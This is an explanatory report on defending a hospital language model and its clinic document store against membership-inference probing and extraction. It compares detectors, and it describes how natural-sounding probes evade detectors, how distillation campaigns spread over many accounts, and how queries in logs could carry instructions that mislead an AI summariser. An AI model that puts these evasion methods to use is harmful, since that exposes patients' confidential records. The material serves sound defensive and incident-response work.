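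One attack, SeqKD, takes its queries from a fixed pool, four-fifths of which are prompts that people sent to chatbots. MMD flagged none of SeqKD's 20 groups of queries, while SEAT and PRADA flagged one each. The other attack, QEDKS, generates questions from templates and from the model's earlier answers. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 of QEDKS's groups, and PRADA flagged none.

The benchmark used groups of only 50 queries, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for windows of 1,500. It also had only four ordinary groups for measuring false alarms. MMD and SEAT flagged none of them, and PRADA flagged one, which gives its false positive rate of 25%. Group size is unlikely to explain why MMD missed SeqKD completely, because groups of the same size were enough to catch QEDKS. A more plausible reason is that SeqKD's queries came from much the same kind of source as ordinary traffic,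 so the detector had almost no difference to measure.

Membership probing of the hospital model would probably look more like SeqKD than QEDKS, because the prober would send clinic letters, as the model's customers do. A brief search found no test of MMD, SEAT or PRADA on membership probing, so the 93.7% and 59.0% detection rates should not be read as estimates for membership probing.

The company could test the detector itself fairly cheaply. An auditor would run a membership test on the model, mix the queries into logged traffic at 5% and 10%, and count how many windows the detector flags. The auditor should try both original letters and plausible reconstructions, since an outsider is more likely to have only part of a record.

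MMD uses only the text of the queries, so it would also help to examine other features of the requests. For example, a clinician drafting a letter has little reason to ask for the probability of each word. If few customers use that option, counting such requests by account might reveal a prober whom the text detector misses. The count wouldn't help under label-only access, where the option doesn't exist.

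### Probing a document store

In a retrieval system, a member is a document in the store. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the model may never have trained on the document, so there may be no difference in loss to measure. They add that the system copies relevant documents into the prompt before the model answers, so the answer can reveal more than if the model had only trained on them. A prober can ask about details found only in the target document and check whether the answer contains them.

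Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* that membership of a document store can reveal a diagnosis too, if the store serves a medical question-answering tool that covers one disease. A cancer clinic would face this risk if it connected the hospital company's model to its current letters.

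Some probes are recognizable by their wording, such as a question about whether a passage appears in the model's context or an instruction to fill in missing words from a document. Naseh and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, a few examples and used it to classify queries as natural or as attempts to probe the context. It flagged between 63% and 100% of the queries from six earlier attacks, most of which used fixed templates. It flagged only 1.2% of the queries from the researchers' own attack, which uses up to 30 natural-sounding questions about each document.

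*E-MIA* (2026) found that detection models let through up to 100% of probes worded as exam questions. Kulkarni and colleagues note that such probing breaks no obvious rule of the service, so the prober can plausibly deny wrongdoing. A clinician and a prober may ask the same question about a patient's last scan, and no classifier can then tell them apart by wording alone.

### Mirabel's signal and response

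*Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, by Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), introduced Mirabel, a detector that uses the similarity between the query and every document in the store rather than the query's wording. A retrieval system already calculates these similarities to decide which documents to retrieve. For an ordinary query, they roughly follow a bell curve. A probe about a specific document produces one similarity far above the rest, but only if that document is in the store.

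Even an ordinary query has a closest document, so Mirabel needs to know how close is too close. It sets aside the highest similarity and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the others. It then estimates how high the maximum of n values from a bell curve would normally go, using the Gumbel distribution, which describes such maximums. The threshold is

μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n),

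where n is the number of documents and c sets how strict the test is. Choi and colleagues used c = 2.97, which corresponds to a significance level of 5%.

Suppose the clinic's store holds 10,000 letters, and a query's similarity to them has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The square root of 2 ln 10,000 is 4.29, so the threshold is 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.03, or about 0.65 if the terms are added before rounding. If the closest letter has a similarity of 0.60, Mirabel lets the query through. At 0.80, it flags the query and identifies that letter as the likely target.

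When Mirabel flags a query, it removes the closest document from the results and lets the system answer from the others. A prober could infer from a refusal that the document is in the store, because the detector is meant to flag probes only when it is. Hiding the document should instead produce an answer similar to the one the prober would get if the document had never been in the store.

Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel on three public collections of scientific and medical documents: NFCorpus on nutrition and health, SCIDOCS on scientific papers, and TREC-COVID on the coronavirus. Against the natural-sounding attack from Naseh and colleagues, it flagged 89% of probes about stored documents on the first two collections and 62% on TREC-COVID. Hiding the probed document reduced the attack's accuracy from 90% to 49% on NFCorpus, from 87% to 51% on SCIDOCS and from 76% to 58% on TREC-COVID.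 Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The defence was weaker against an attack that asks the model to fill in missing words, which was still 64% accurate on TREC-COVID.

The researchers measured the effect on ordinary users by asking general-knowledge questions with Wikipedia as the document store. With Mirabel, the system included the correct answer in 70% of its responses to one set of trivia questions, down from 73% without it. Hiding a page does little damage when several others contain the same fact, but a patient's latest scan result may appear in only one letter, and hiding that letter could prevent the system from answering correctly.

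### False alarms on specialised collections

Choi and colleagues did not report false positive rates, but their precision figures imply that Mirabel flagged about 25% of ordinary queries on NFCorpus and 26% on SCIDOCS. It flagged none on TREC-COVID, which had only 50 ordinary queries. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) reported much higher false positive rates on the same collections. It also tested a GPT-4 detector, and ran both detectors against a new attack that asks five natural-sounding questions about each document.

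| Collection | Ordinary queries Mirabel flagged | Probes Mirabel flagged | Ordinary queries GPT-4 flagged | Probes GPT-4 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 59.6% | 73.8% | 3.3% | 6.1% |
| SCIDOCS | 88.1% | 99.1% | 15.1% | 26.3% |
| TREC-COVID | 51.8% | 45.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

On TREC-COVID, both detectors flagged ordinary queries more often than probes, so a flagged query was slightly less likely than average to be a probe. On SCIDOCS, Mirabel detected 99.1% of probes but also flagged about 88% of ordinary queries. At those rates, if a system received 10,000 queries in a day and 100 of them were probes, Mirabel would flag 99 probes and about 8,720 ordinary queries. Only 1.1% of its alerts would be correct, barely more than the 1% an analyst would get by picking queries at random. The GPT-4 detector caught 75% to 99% of the more templated probes, so it may still be useful against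 careless attackers.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute Mirabel's false alarms to users of specialised collections, who often ask about a particular document or refine a question on one topic. Both habits produce the same spike in similarity as a probe. This explanation is convincing, though incomplete. If ordinary similarities followed a bell curve, a 5% significance level should not produce false positive rates above 50%.

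It isn't clear why Choi and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues got such different results on the same three collections. They used different models to convert text into vectors, which could change the similarities. The results differ for attacks as well as ordinary queries. On NFCorpus, Choi and colleagues caught every fill-in-the-words probe, while Nguyen and colleagues caught only 45%. Each team also had a reason to emphasise results that suited its paper, since one was presenting a defence and the other an attack. An operator can't use either set of false positive rates to predict the rate for its own store, but even the lower rates of about 25% would be troublesome in a clinic.

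Clinic staff routinely look up a single patient's letter, which is exactly what Mirabel detects. Each false alarm would remove the most relevant letter from the results. A doctor who asked about a patient's last dose of chemotherapy might get an answer based on an older letter, with no warning that a newer one existed. The clinic should therefore first run Mirabel without the hiding step, recording alerts but leaving answers unchanged. It could then measure the false positive rate on its own traffic before putting any patient at risk.

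It could also judge the alerts together, as MMD does with queries. The natural-sounding attacks ask five to 30 questions about a document, and a prober with a list of names would repeat this for many patients. An account that triggers alerts for dozens of patients its user has no role in treating is more suspicious than one that triggers 30 alerts for a single patient under the user's care. Neither team tested using Mirabel this way, and it would still miss a prober who asked about only one person.

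### Decoys and canaries

Decoys are planted material meant to reveal attackers or waste their effort. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) presents Knowledge Trap, a decoy against model extraction. It gives each query a suspicion score that starts at 0.20. A length of at least eight tokens adds 0.15, words such as "define" or "explain" can add another 0.15, and a long session can add up to 0.35. Once the score exceeds 0.6, the service adds mentions of obscure topics, such as obsolete medical theories, to its answers. The information is accurate but of little use for training a copy. Attack software that takes its next question from the previous answer then wastes queries on these topics.

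The scoring is crude. With the settings Dai and Dong used, a long query with the full score for keywords starts at 0.50, and the rest of the score depends on the session's length. If the service assumes that an attacker will send 1,000 queries, the score passes 0.6 at the 143rd query. Almost every request to draft a clinical letter has at least eight tokens, so on the hospital model the score would mostly measure how long someone had been working. Dai and Dong acknowledge that an attacker can also delay the rise in the score by splitting the queries over several sessions.

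Knowledge Trap reduced the agreement between the copy and the original model by an average of 6.2%, so it works more as a diversion than as a detector. It would be even less useful against membership probing, because a prober already has a list of people to test and has no reason to follow up an unfamiliar topic in an answer.

The clinic could get a more direct alarm by adding a canary to its document store, such as a letter about an invented patient with a unique name, and watching for answers that contain the name. Staff would have no reason to ask for that patient, so an answer quoting the letter could be a sign that someone was copying documents in bulk. The canary would not detect an employer asking about a real job applicant, because the employer would never mention the invented patient. The clinic would also have to keep the letter out of clinical work. Otherwise, if a doctor asked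 the system to list everyone with a particular tumour, the list could include the invented patient.

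## Deciding whether an alert is an attack

An alert from a detector such as MMD shows only that some traffic looked unusual. Before the hospital company suspends an account or calls its lawyers, it has to estimate how likely it is that the alert reflects a real attack. That depends on how common attacks are as well as how good the detector is.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company's service fills 2,000 traffic windows a week, one of them contains real probing, and the detector flags it. At MMD's false positive rate in testing, 0.3%, the detector would also flag about six of the other 1,999 windows, so about one alert in seven would be real. At a false positive rate of 5%, there would be about 100 false alerts, and about 1% of alerts would be real.

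Even these figures are for a detector that never misses a probe. If it catches only 59% of probes, as MMD did when attacks made up 5% of the traffic, about one alert in eleven is an attack.

More evidence can greatly change the probability that an alert is real. Suppose 80% of windows with real probing include requests for word probabilities, but only 5% of ordinary windows do. If those requests are unrelated to whatever sets off MMD, they will appear in 5% of the six weekly false alarms, or 0.3 a week on average. An alert with such requests is then real 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73% of the time.

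It is easier to add more evidence to this calculation using odds. The odds that an MMD alert is real are 1 to 6. Requests for probabilities are 16 times as common in attacks as in ordinary traffic (80% divided by 5%), so they raise the odds to 16 to 6. If there are no such requests, the chance of an attack falls from 14% to about 3%.

The AI developer Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to stop people getting harmful answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first classifier can be allowed more false alarms because a flagged user gets another check instead of a refusal.

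One real probe a week is probably too high an estimate, since nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious membership attack on a production model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, none of which is probing for training data, although Anthropic chose only notable cases. If the hospital company faced one real probe a year, MMD would raise about 312 false alarms for each real one. An alert accompanied by requests for probabilities would indicate a real probe only 5% of the time, and another independent signal of the same quality would raise that to 45%. The company can't measure how often it is attacked, so it should repeat the calculation with several attack rates.

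### When signals share a cause

The 73% figure holds only if MMD's false alarms are no more likely than other windows to include requests for probabilities, but often they will be. For example, a hospital evaluating the model might send hundreds of similar letters with probabilities switched on, which would both raise MMD's score and add such requests. If half of MMD's false alarms include these requests, three false alarms remain each week and the figure falls to 21%. If 80% do, the requests are as common in false alarms as in attacks, so they don't help the analyst distinguish between the two.

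| Evidence | Real alerts a week | False alarms a week | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with a 5% false positive rate | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Detector with a 0.3% false positive rate | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| The same, plus requests for probabilities, independent | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| The same, with requests in half of false alarms | 0.8 | 3 | 21% |
| The same, with requests in 80% of false alarms | 0.8 | 4.8 | 14% |

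The company should therefore measure how often a signal appears in alerts that analysts have closed as harmless, rather than in ordinary traffic. Collecting about 60 of these alerts would take ten weeks. If three of them included requests for probabilities, the best estimate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. The chance that an alert with both signals is a real attack would then be between 49% and 93%.

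### Signals and their innocent explanations

Every signal that suggests probing also has an ordinary cause, and an analyst needs to know what would tell them apart.

| Signal | Why a prober might produce it | Innocent explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries resemble letters about real people, or records from a known dataset | The prober needs a record to test | Clinicians write about real patients; researchers benchmark models on public datasets | Does the hospital treat these patients? |
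| Near-duplicate queries | The prober tests variations of one record | A clinician refines a letter; a software team repeats the same tests after each update (regression testing) | Do the repeats end in a finished letter, or follow an update? |
| Requests for word probabilities | They reveal the loss directly | An application highlights words the model was unsure of | Has this customer's software always requested them? |
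| Very short outputs | The prober wants a score or a yes or no, and has no use for a draft | Autocomplete; automatic checks that the service is running | Do the prompts contain whole letters? |
| New accounts share a payment card or network address | One person spreads the probing over many accounts | A hospital pays for all its staff and connects them through one address | Did the hospital create the accounts? |

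Most of these checks depend on facts that aren't in the query log. Suppose an account sends 300 complete letters overnight, asks for word probabilities and limits each answer to one word. If the letters describe invented patients and the account sent the same 300 after the last software update, the batch is a regression test. If they describe 300 employees of a local firm, most of whom have never been patients at the hospital, it is hard to think of a drafting task that would explain them. A detector could flag both batches in the same way. The company would need the hospital's help to tell them apart, because only the hospital knows whom it treats.

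An authorised audit can produce most of these signals. The company should keep a list of approved audits with their accounts, dates and types of query. It should still confirm the queries with the auditor before closing an alert, in case someone has stolen the auditor's login. A researcher who probes without permission but means no harm will not be on the list.

In the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, responders first confirm that unusual behaviour is a security incident. They then estimate whom and what it affects before assigning a priority.

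### Linking accounts that work together

A prober with 10,000 letters to test could open 100 accounts and send 20 letters a day from each for five days. A clinician who drafts three letters an hour sends about as many a day. No single account would stand out, so the analyst has to find out which accounts belong to the same prober.

The best public evidence of how operators decide whether an alert is an attack comes from model extraction attacks, also called distillation attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described three campaigns to copy Claude's abilities, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily send. Anthropic connected the accounts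 through their network addresses and the technical details attached to their requests. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

Anthropic does not give its exact method, but a simple version for the hospital company would work like this.

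1. Record each account's payment card, devices, network addresses, client software, creation date and hours of use.
2. Link two accounts if they share a trait that very few others have, or several more common ones.
3. Pool the queries from each group of linked accounts into one traffic window.
4. Run the detector on the pooled window, and check whether the queries work through a single list of people.

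Linking accounts also has a base-rate problem, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. With 2,000 accounts there are about two million pairs. If two unrelated accounts share a trait by chance one time in 10,000, that trait creates about 200 false links. Also requiring a second, independent trait that matches by chance one time in 100 leaves about two. A shared network address is almost no evidence of a link inside a hospital, where everyone may use the same one, but a payment card shared by accounts at supposedly unrelated clinics deserves attention. Chaining links together is also risky. If one account shares a card with a colleague's account, and the colleague's account shares an address with a whole ward, a rule that follows every link puts the whole ward in one group.

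Operators also look at how accounts begin and end. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published joint guidance on extraction campaigns by Chinese AI companies. They advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because the campaigns spread their traffic over all of them. Google reported in May 2026 that attackers register accounts automatically and cycle through them. An operator that deletes its records of closed accounts would lose many of the links between them.

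The user of an account in a suspicious group isn't necessarily an attacker. Anthropic found one proxy network, a reseller that hides its customers' identities, that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An operator that closes the whole group may also cut off those customers.

OpenAI closes whole groups of coordinated accounts, banning between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier the same month, 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) collected complaints from banned ChatGPT users, some of whom said they had broken no rules. OpenAI had not explained those bans, so the complaints don't show how many were mistakes. The same article describes a clearer error, in which OpenAI suspended a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse",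 then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. A similar mistake at the hospital company could leave clinicians without their drafting tool for a week and a half.

Working out who controls a group is even harder. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, but it did not publish the data. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of another campaign without offering hard evidence. The hospital company can open an incident without identifying who is responsible if it can show that the accounts are probably working together and that nobody authorised the testing.

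### How far the extraction campaigns are a guide

All these campaigns targeted the model's abilities, not its training data. Anthropic says the three companies sought abilities including reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, but does not explain how it links prompts or accounts. The operators described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* also wanted the model's hidden reasoning, and did not gain direct access to stored user conversations.

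The label "model extraction" doesn't always identify an attacker's goal. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both copying a model's abilities and recovering its training data. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses it only for copying, and says such attacks don't usually threaten ordinary users because they leave confidentiality intact. But a successful membership attack on the hospital model would breach patients' confidentiality.

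The methods for linking accounts should work reasonably well for membership probing too, because a shared payment card can link accounts whatever their users ask the model. The methods that examine queries are less likely to work, because Anthropic recognised its attackers partly by their huge volumes of repetitive prompts, and testing 10,000 letters once each takes about 1,600 times fewer queries than the three campaigns used.

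Anthropic's later results also depend on what the attackers were asking for. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new defences cut the data that attackers collected by 90% to 99%. One of them is a two-stage classifier with a false positive rate below 0.1%, as 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, though it still blocks a few legitimate requests. It catches attempts such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. A classifier for membership probing would probably raise many more false alarms, because clinicians have good reason to submit clinic letters but no reason to ask for such a translation.

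### Severity and when to open an incident

The company can open an incident before it is sure of an attack. If opening one costs C and a prompt response to a real attack prevents harm worth H, opening it makes sense when the chance of an attack is greater than C / H. For example, if an incident takes $2,000 of staff time and a prompt response would prevent $20,000 of harm, the company should open one when the chance of an attack is above 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if the response would prevent only $4,000 of harm.

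The Coalition for Secure AI recommends ranking incidents by severity, how far the damage reaches, regulatory exposure and the effect on patients or customers. A brief search found no published severity scale for membership probing, so the scores and thresholds below are illustrative. The analyst adds up the points for the four factors.

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
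| Sensitivity of the data | Membership reveals nothing private | Membership reveals something personal, such as where someone received care | Membership reveals a diagnosis or a similar secret |
| Access granted | Answers only, with a strict query limit | Answers only, with no strict limit | Word probabilities, or answers drawn from stored documents |
| Volume | One person apparently tested | 2 to 99 people | 100 people or more |
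| Signs of success | None | Some queries closely match records in the training data | Follow-up queries concentrate on people who are members |

| Total score | Open an incident when the chance of an attack reaches |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 50% |
| 3–5 | 25% |
| 6–8 | 10% |
| Any score, with a confirmed data exposure | No minimum: open one immediately |

The batch of 300 letters about a firm's employees would score 7 if some of them closely matched letters in the training data. If there is one real probe a week, MMD's alert alone gives a 14% chance of an attack, which is enough to open an incident. If there is one a year, the chance would be only 5% even after counting the requests for probabilities, and the analyst would need further evidence, such as the hospital's confirmation that it doesn't treat these people. A similar test of one patient would score 5, so opening an incident would require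 a 25% chance of an attack. The harm to that patient could be just as great, so the company might reasonably set a lower threshold for a targeted search.

A confirmed exposure needs no minimum because it matters even if nobody attacked. If an answer reproduces part of another patient's letter, the company must deal with the disclosure whether the user was a blackmailer or a nurse. Waiting for proof of an attacker would be a poor rule for AI incidents in general. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021 did not involve an attacker.

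## Containing the probing and preserving evidence

If the hospital company's engineers rush to fix the model when an incident opens, they can destroy the evidence of what the prober learned. *Incident Response*, a set of university course notes from 2026, describes destroying evidence to stop the damage as the most common mistake in this work. Its example is switching off a hacked computer, which erases the memory holding its running programs and encryption keys. Overwriting a model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, can also destroy evidence.

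Suppose a prober spends a weekend testing letters about a local firm's employees. On Monday an engineer replaces the model with last month's version, overwrites the current weights and tightens the output filter. Nobody can now measure the weekend model's loss on each letter or check which answers the old filter would have blocked. If the logs don't include the answers either, the company may have to treat every patient the prober asked about as exposed.

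### The first day in order

The company should copy the evidence that will disappear soonest, then restrict access, and only then change the model or its filters.

1. **Stop automatic deletion.** Pause any scheduled job that deletes old logs, purges closed accounts, rebuilds the document index or retrains the model. This takes minutes and users won't notice.
2. **Copy short-lived evidence.** Save open sessions, conversation memory, recent request logs and the current state of the document index.
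3. **Restrict access.** Limit or suspend the suspected accounts.
4. **Copy the rest.** Save the weights, filters, settings and training records. This may take hours, but blocking an account doesn't alter any of them.
5. **Change the filters or the model.** Keep the old version.
6. **Check that the probing has stopped.** Search other accounts for the same pattern.

Pausing retraining matters most if the company trains on what its users type. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tracking which user inputs enter the training data. If a prober's invented referral letter entered the next training run, the letter would become a member of the training set, and later tests on it would be misleading.

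Sources differ on whether to copy or restrict first. The Coalition's framework, version 1.0, dated 27 October 2025, calls for forensic copies before containment, whereas the course notes call for isolating the machine and then copying its memory. For a hosted model the difference is small, because the company can block requests at the gateway, the software that receives them, without changing the model. The company should copy first if that takes minutes, and block first if the model is already giving out patients' letters. Either way, it should copy the evidence before changing the model. The Coalition's list of containment steps includes purging conversation history, which would destroy evidence if the team had not copied it first.

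### What NIST's guidance covers

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), also known as SP 800-61r3, sets out a general lifecycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Containment and evidence collection both belong to Respond. Because recovery now often takes weeks or months, teams pass on lessons as they learn them, rather than in a review at the end of the cycle as in the previous version.

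SP 800-61r3 doesn't give detailed procedures, because NIST decided that they change too often and vary too much between organisations. NIST hasn't yet updated it for attacks on AI, and its bulletin of 2 November 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, lists both that update and evidence collection as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI.) At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon presented plans for two workstreams, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which example incidents would justify new guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers a different problem, AI agents that take significant actions without being instructed to.

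NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, is also unfinished. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025. It drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). In April 2026, the roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) still listed a public draft, another workshop and the final version as upcoming. A NIST page from August lists the profile as a draft, and a brief search found no later version. For now, an operator has to combine NIST's general lifecycle with more specific advice from elsewhere.

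### What each item of evidence proves

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging twelve things:

- the time, the user's identity and a session identifier
- the prompt and the model's answer
- the model's name and version
- the number of tokens and the response time
- any documents retrieved and any software tools used
- the model's confidence score and measures of drift (changes in inputs or outputs over time)

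The list leaves out the decoding settings, which control how the model chooses words from its probabilities. According to another part of the framework, investigators need every parameter used. The hospital company should therefore log the decoding settings for each request, including whether the user asked for word probabilities.

The table also includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the training-data manifest, which lists the records used in training.

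| Evidence | What it can prove | What the company can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which people the prober tested | Count calls from the cloud host's logs; ask the hospital whether its software kept copies |
| Raw outputs | What the prober received | Rerun the prompts on the saved weights to get an estimate |
| Account and network records | Which accounts sent the queries, and which may belong together | Ask the cloud host, the payment company and the hospital |
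| Model version and weights | What the model could reveal at the time | Train again on the same data, which gives only a similar model |
| Decoding settings | How random the answers were, and whether the prober could get probabilities | Recover the defaults from old versions of the software |
| System prompt | What instructions the model had | Recover it from old versions of the software |
| Filter versions | Which answers the filters would have blocked | Recover them from old versions or ask the supplier |
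| Retrieval index | Which documents the system could find | Rebuild it from backups and document dates |
| Training-data manifest | Which letters were members | Reconstruct it from the training files, if they survive |

The company must start logging prompts, outputs, account activity, each request's settings and retrieved documents before any incident, because it can't record them afterwards. It can usually copy the other items on the first day, provided nobody has overwritten them. It should keep past versions of the model as well as the current one, because the probing may have begun on an earlier one. Cisco's incident-response team warns that extraction may have gone on for months before anyone notices.

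If a supplier hosts the underlying model, the company may be unable to copy the weights. It can still record the exact model version and ask the supplier to preserve it, preferably under a contract that already requires the supplier to do so.

### Why raw outputs are irreplaceable

A language model usually chooses each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the model gave each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 90%, the chance of getting exactly the same answer again is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. For a heavily memorised passage of the same length, with a probability of 99% for each token, the chance is about 37%.

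Because a model's answers can vary randomly, rerunning a prompt many times can show how readily the model produces a patient's details, but not whether this prober received them. Even with the randomness switched off, tiny rounding differences between servers can change one word, which can then change the rest of the answer.

Word probabilities are easier to recover. The weights and the text determine them, apart from rounding, so the company can recalculate the loss on a letter if it has the prompt and the right version of the model. A log without outputs might therefore be enough to investigate a loss-based membership test, but it would lack much of the evidence needed to investigate data extraction.

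The company should save each answer both as the model produced it and as the user received it after filtering. A log that automatically masks names would hide the details investigators most need.

### Hashing and chain of custody

Months later, the company may have to show a court or regulator that nobody has altered its copies of the evidence. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and changing even one comma produces a completely different code. The company calculates the code when it makes each copy and again whenever someone uses that copy. If the codes match, the file has not changed.

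A matching hash doesn't prove that the log was accurate when it was hashed. Someone with access to both the file and its hash could also replace them together, so the company should keep the hashes where its engineers can't change them, such as with an outside lawyer.

Chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence. An entry might record that an engineer exported the gateway log at 9:12, calculated its hash and gave an encrypted copy to the incident lead at 9:30. NIST notes that teams might not use formal chain-of-custody procedures for every incident, since most malware cases never lead to prosecution. The procedures are worthwhile for the hospital model because patients could sue even if nobody identifies the prober.

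The team should also record each containment step and its time. If queries fall by 90% at 10:00, investigators need to know whether the prober gave up or the company had just imposed a limit. Investigators should be careful using an AI tool to summarise the logs, since a prober's queries could contain instructions meant to mislead the tool. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests running such tools in an isolated environment.

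### Choosing how to contain the probing

The choices differ in how quickly they work, how much they disrupt ordinary users and how clearly they alert the prober. These are rough estimates for the hospital company.

| Measure | Time to apply | Cost to ordinary users | Warning to the prober | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling (limiting queries) | Minutes | Low, if the limit is above normal use | Slight | Doesn't stop a test of one person |
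| Removing word probabilities | Minutes to hours | Breaks software that highlights uncertain words | Clear to anyone using them | Label-only tests may still work |
| Stricter output filters | Hours | Blocks some legitimate drafts | Visible in refusals | Doesn't stop tests based on probabilities |
| Suspending accounts | Minutes | High for anyone suspended by mistake | Obvious | The prober may have other accounts |
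| Rolling back the model | Hours, if an old version is ready | Drafts may be worse | May show in changed scores | Useless if the old version trained on the same letters |
| Shutting down | Minutes | Everyone loses the service | Obvious | Stops new queries only |

Throttling works best against long lists of letters. A limit of ten queries an hour, about three times what a clinician normally needs, would lengthen a test of 10,000 letters from about 21 hours to 1,000 hours. A prober with 100 accounts could still finish in ten hours, so linked accounts have to share one limit.

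Cisco advises operators with output filters to turn on aggressive filtering. This could stop the model from quoting a letter, but it does little to prevent membership inference and may help the prober. If a filter blocks any text that matches a training letter, a refusal reveals that the letter was in the training data. Mirabel avoids this problem by hiding documents.

The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests reducing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. That makes sense for erratic answers, but it is a poor choice against membership probing because a lower temperature favours the most probable words, which could make the model reproduce memorised passages more reliably.

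Rolling back helps only if the older version never trained on the letters at risk. Last month's version of the hospital model probably trained on the same 40,000 letters. Returning to the general model would remove their influence but lose the drafting skill that hospitals pay for. A partial rollback could also help a prober who has scores from both versions. If the new version trained on 500 letters that the old one didn't, the prober can try to identify them by looking for letters whose loss changed sharply.

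Shutting down the tool is the safest choice for patients' privacy but the most disruptive for clinics. If 200 clinicians each draft three letters an hour and the tool saves five minutes a letter, every hour of downtime adds 50 hours to their combined workload.

In a suspected membership attack, the company could start by no longer returning probabilities to the suspected accounts and throttling the whole group. It could then suspend the accounts once the hospital confirms that it doesn't treat the people in the letters. It should shut the model down if ordinary users are receiving other patients' details and no narrower measure stops this. Cisco points out that containment can't undo an earlier exposure.

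The company should decide in advance who can order each step. The Coalition's sample plan makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, with engineers doing the work and lawyers consulted. NIST suggests classifying each measure by how long it will last, for example as an emergency fix lasting a few hours or a temporary one lasting two weeks. Otherwise, an emergency limit can become a permanent change to access policy that nobody has considered.

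### Watching a prober or stopping at once

Cutting off a prober may end the company's best chance to learn who they are and which other accounts they use. NIST recommends weighing a quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. It warns that delay can be dangerous because an intruder may gain more access or break into other systems.

Each additional query from a membership prober can expose a patient, even though the prober may never try to break into anything. Suppose the company watches for a day while a prober tests 480 letters an hour. With the same error rates and share of members as in the example of the 10,000 people, the prober would correctly identify about 12 cancer patients and wrongly mark about 11 other people. That is a lot of harm to allow for a better description of the prober.

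The company should search its logs first, because they may already contain much of what it hopes to learn. Past queries can reveal the prober's list of records to test, working hours and linked accounts without exposing anyone else. Live observation is easier to justify when the logs contain little useful information or the prober is testing only invented or public records.

A third option is to redirect the prober to a sandbox, an isolated system where the company can watch without risking the real one. For the hospital company, this could be the general model before fine-tuning, connected to no patient documents. The prober would keep sending queries, but the answers would contain no information from the 40,000 letters. But a careful prober might notice the worse drafts or changed scores. If the suspicion were wrong, a clinician would unknowingly write patients' letters with a worse tool.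 NIST advises talking to the legal department before trying this. The company should also first rule out that the suspected prober is a genuine clinician.

### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

Preserving evidence conflicts with protecting privacy, because investigators want complete prompts and old weights, while data-protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The logs can also be a bigger risk than the model, because anyone who stole them could read the drafts directly, without membership inference. At 600 drafts an hour, a month of 22 eight-hour days adds about 105,600 drafts to the log, more than twice the number of letters in the training data.

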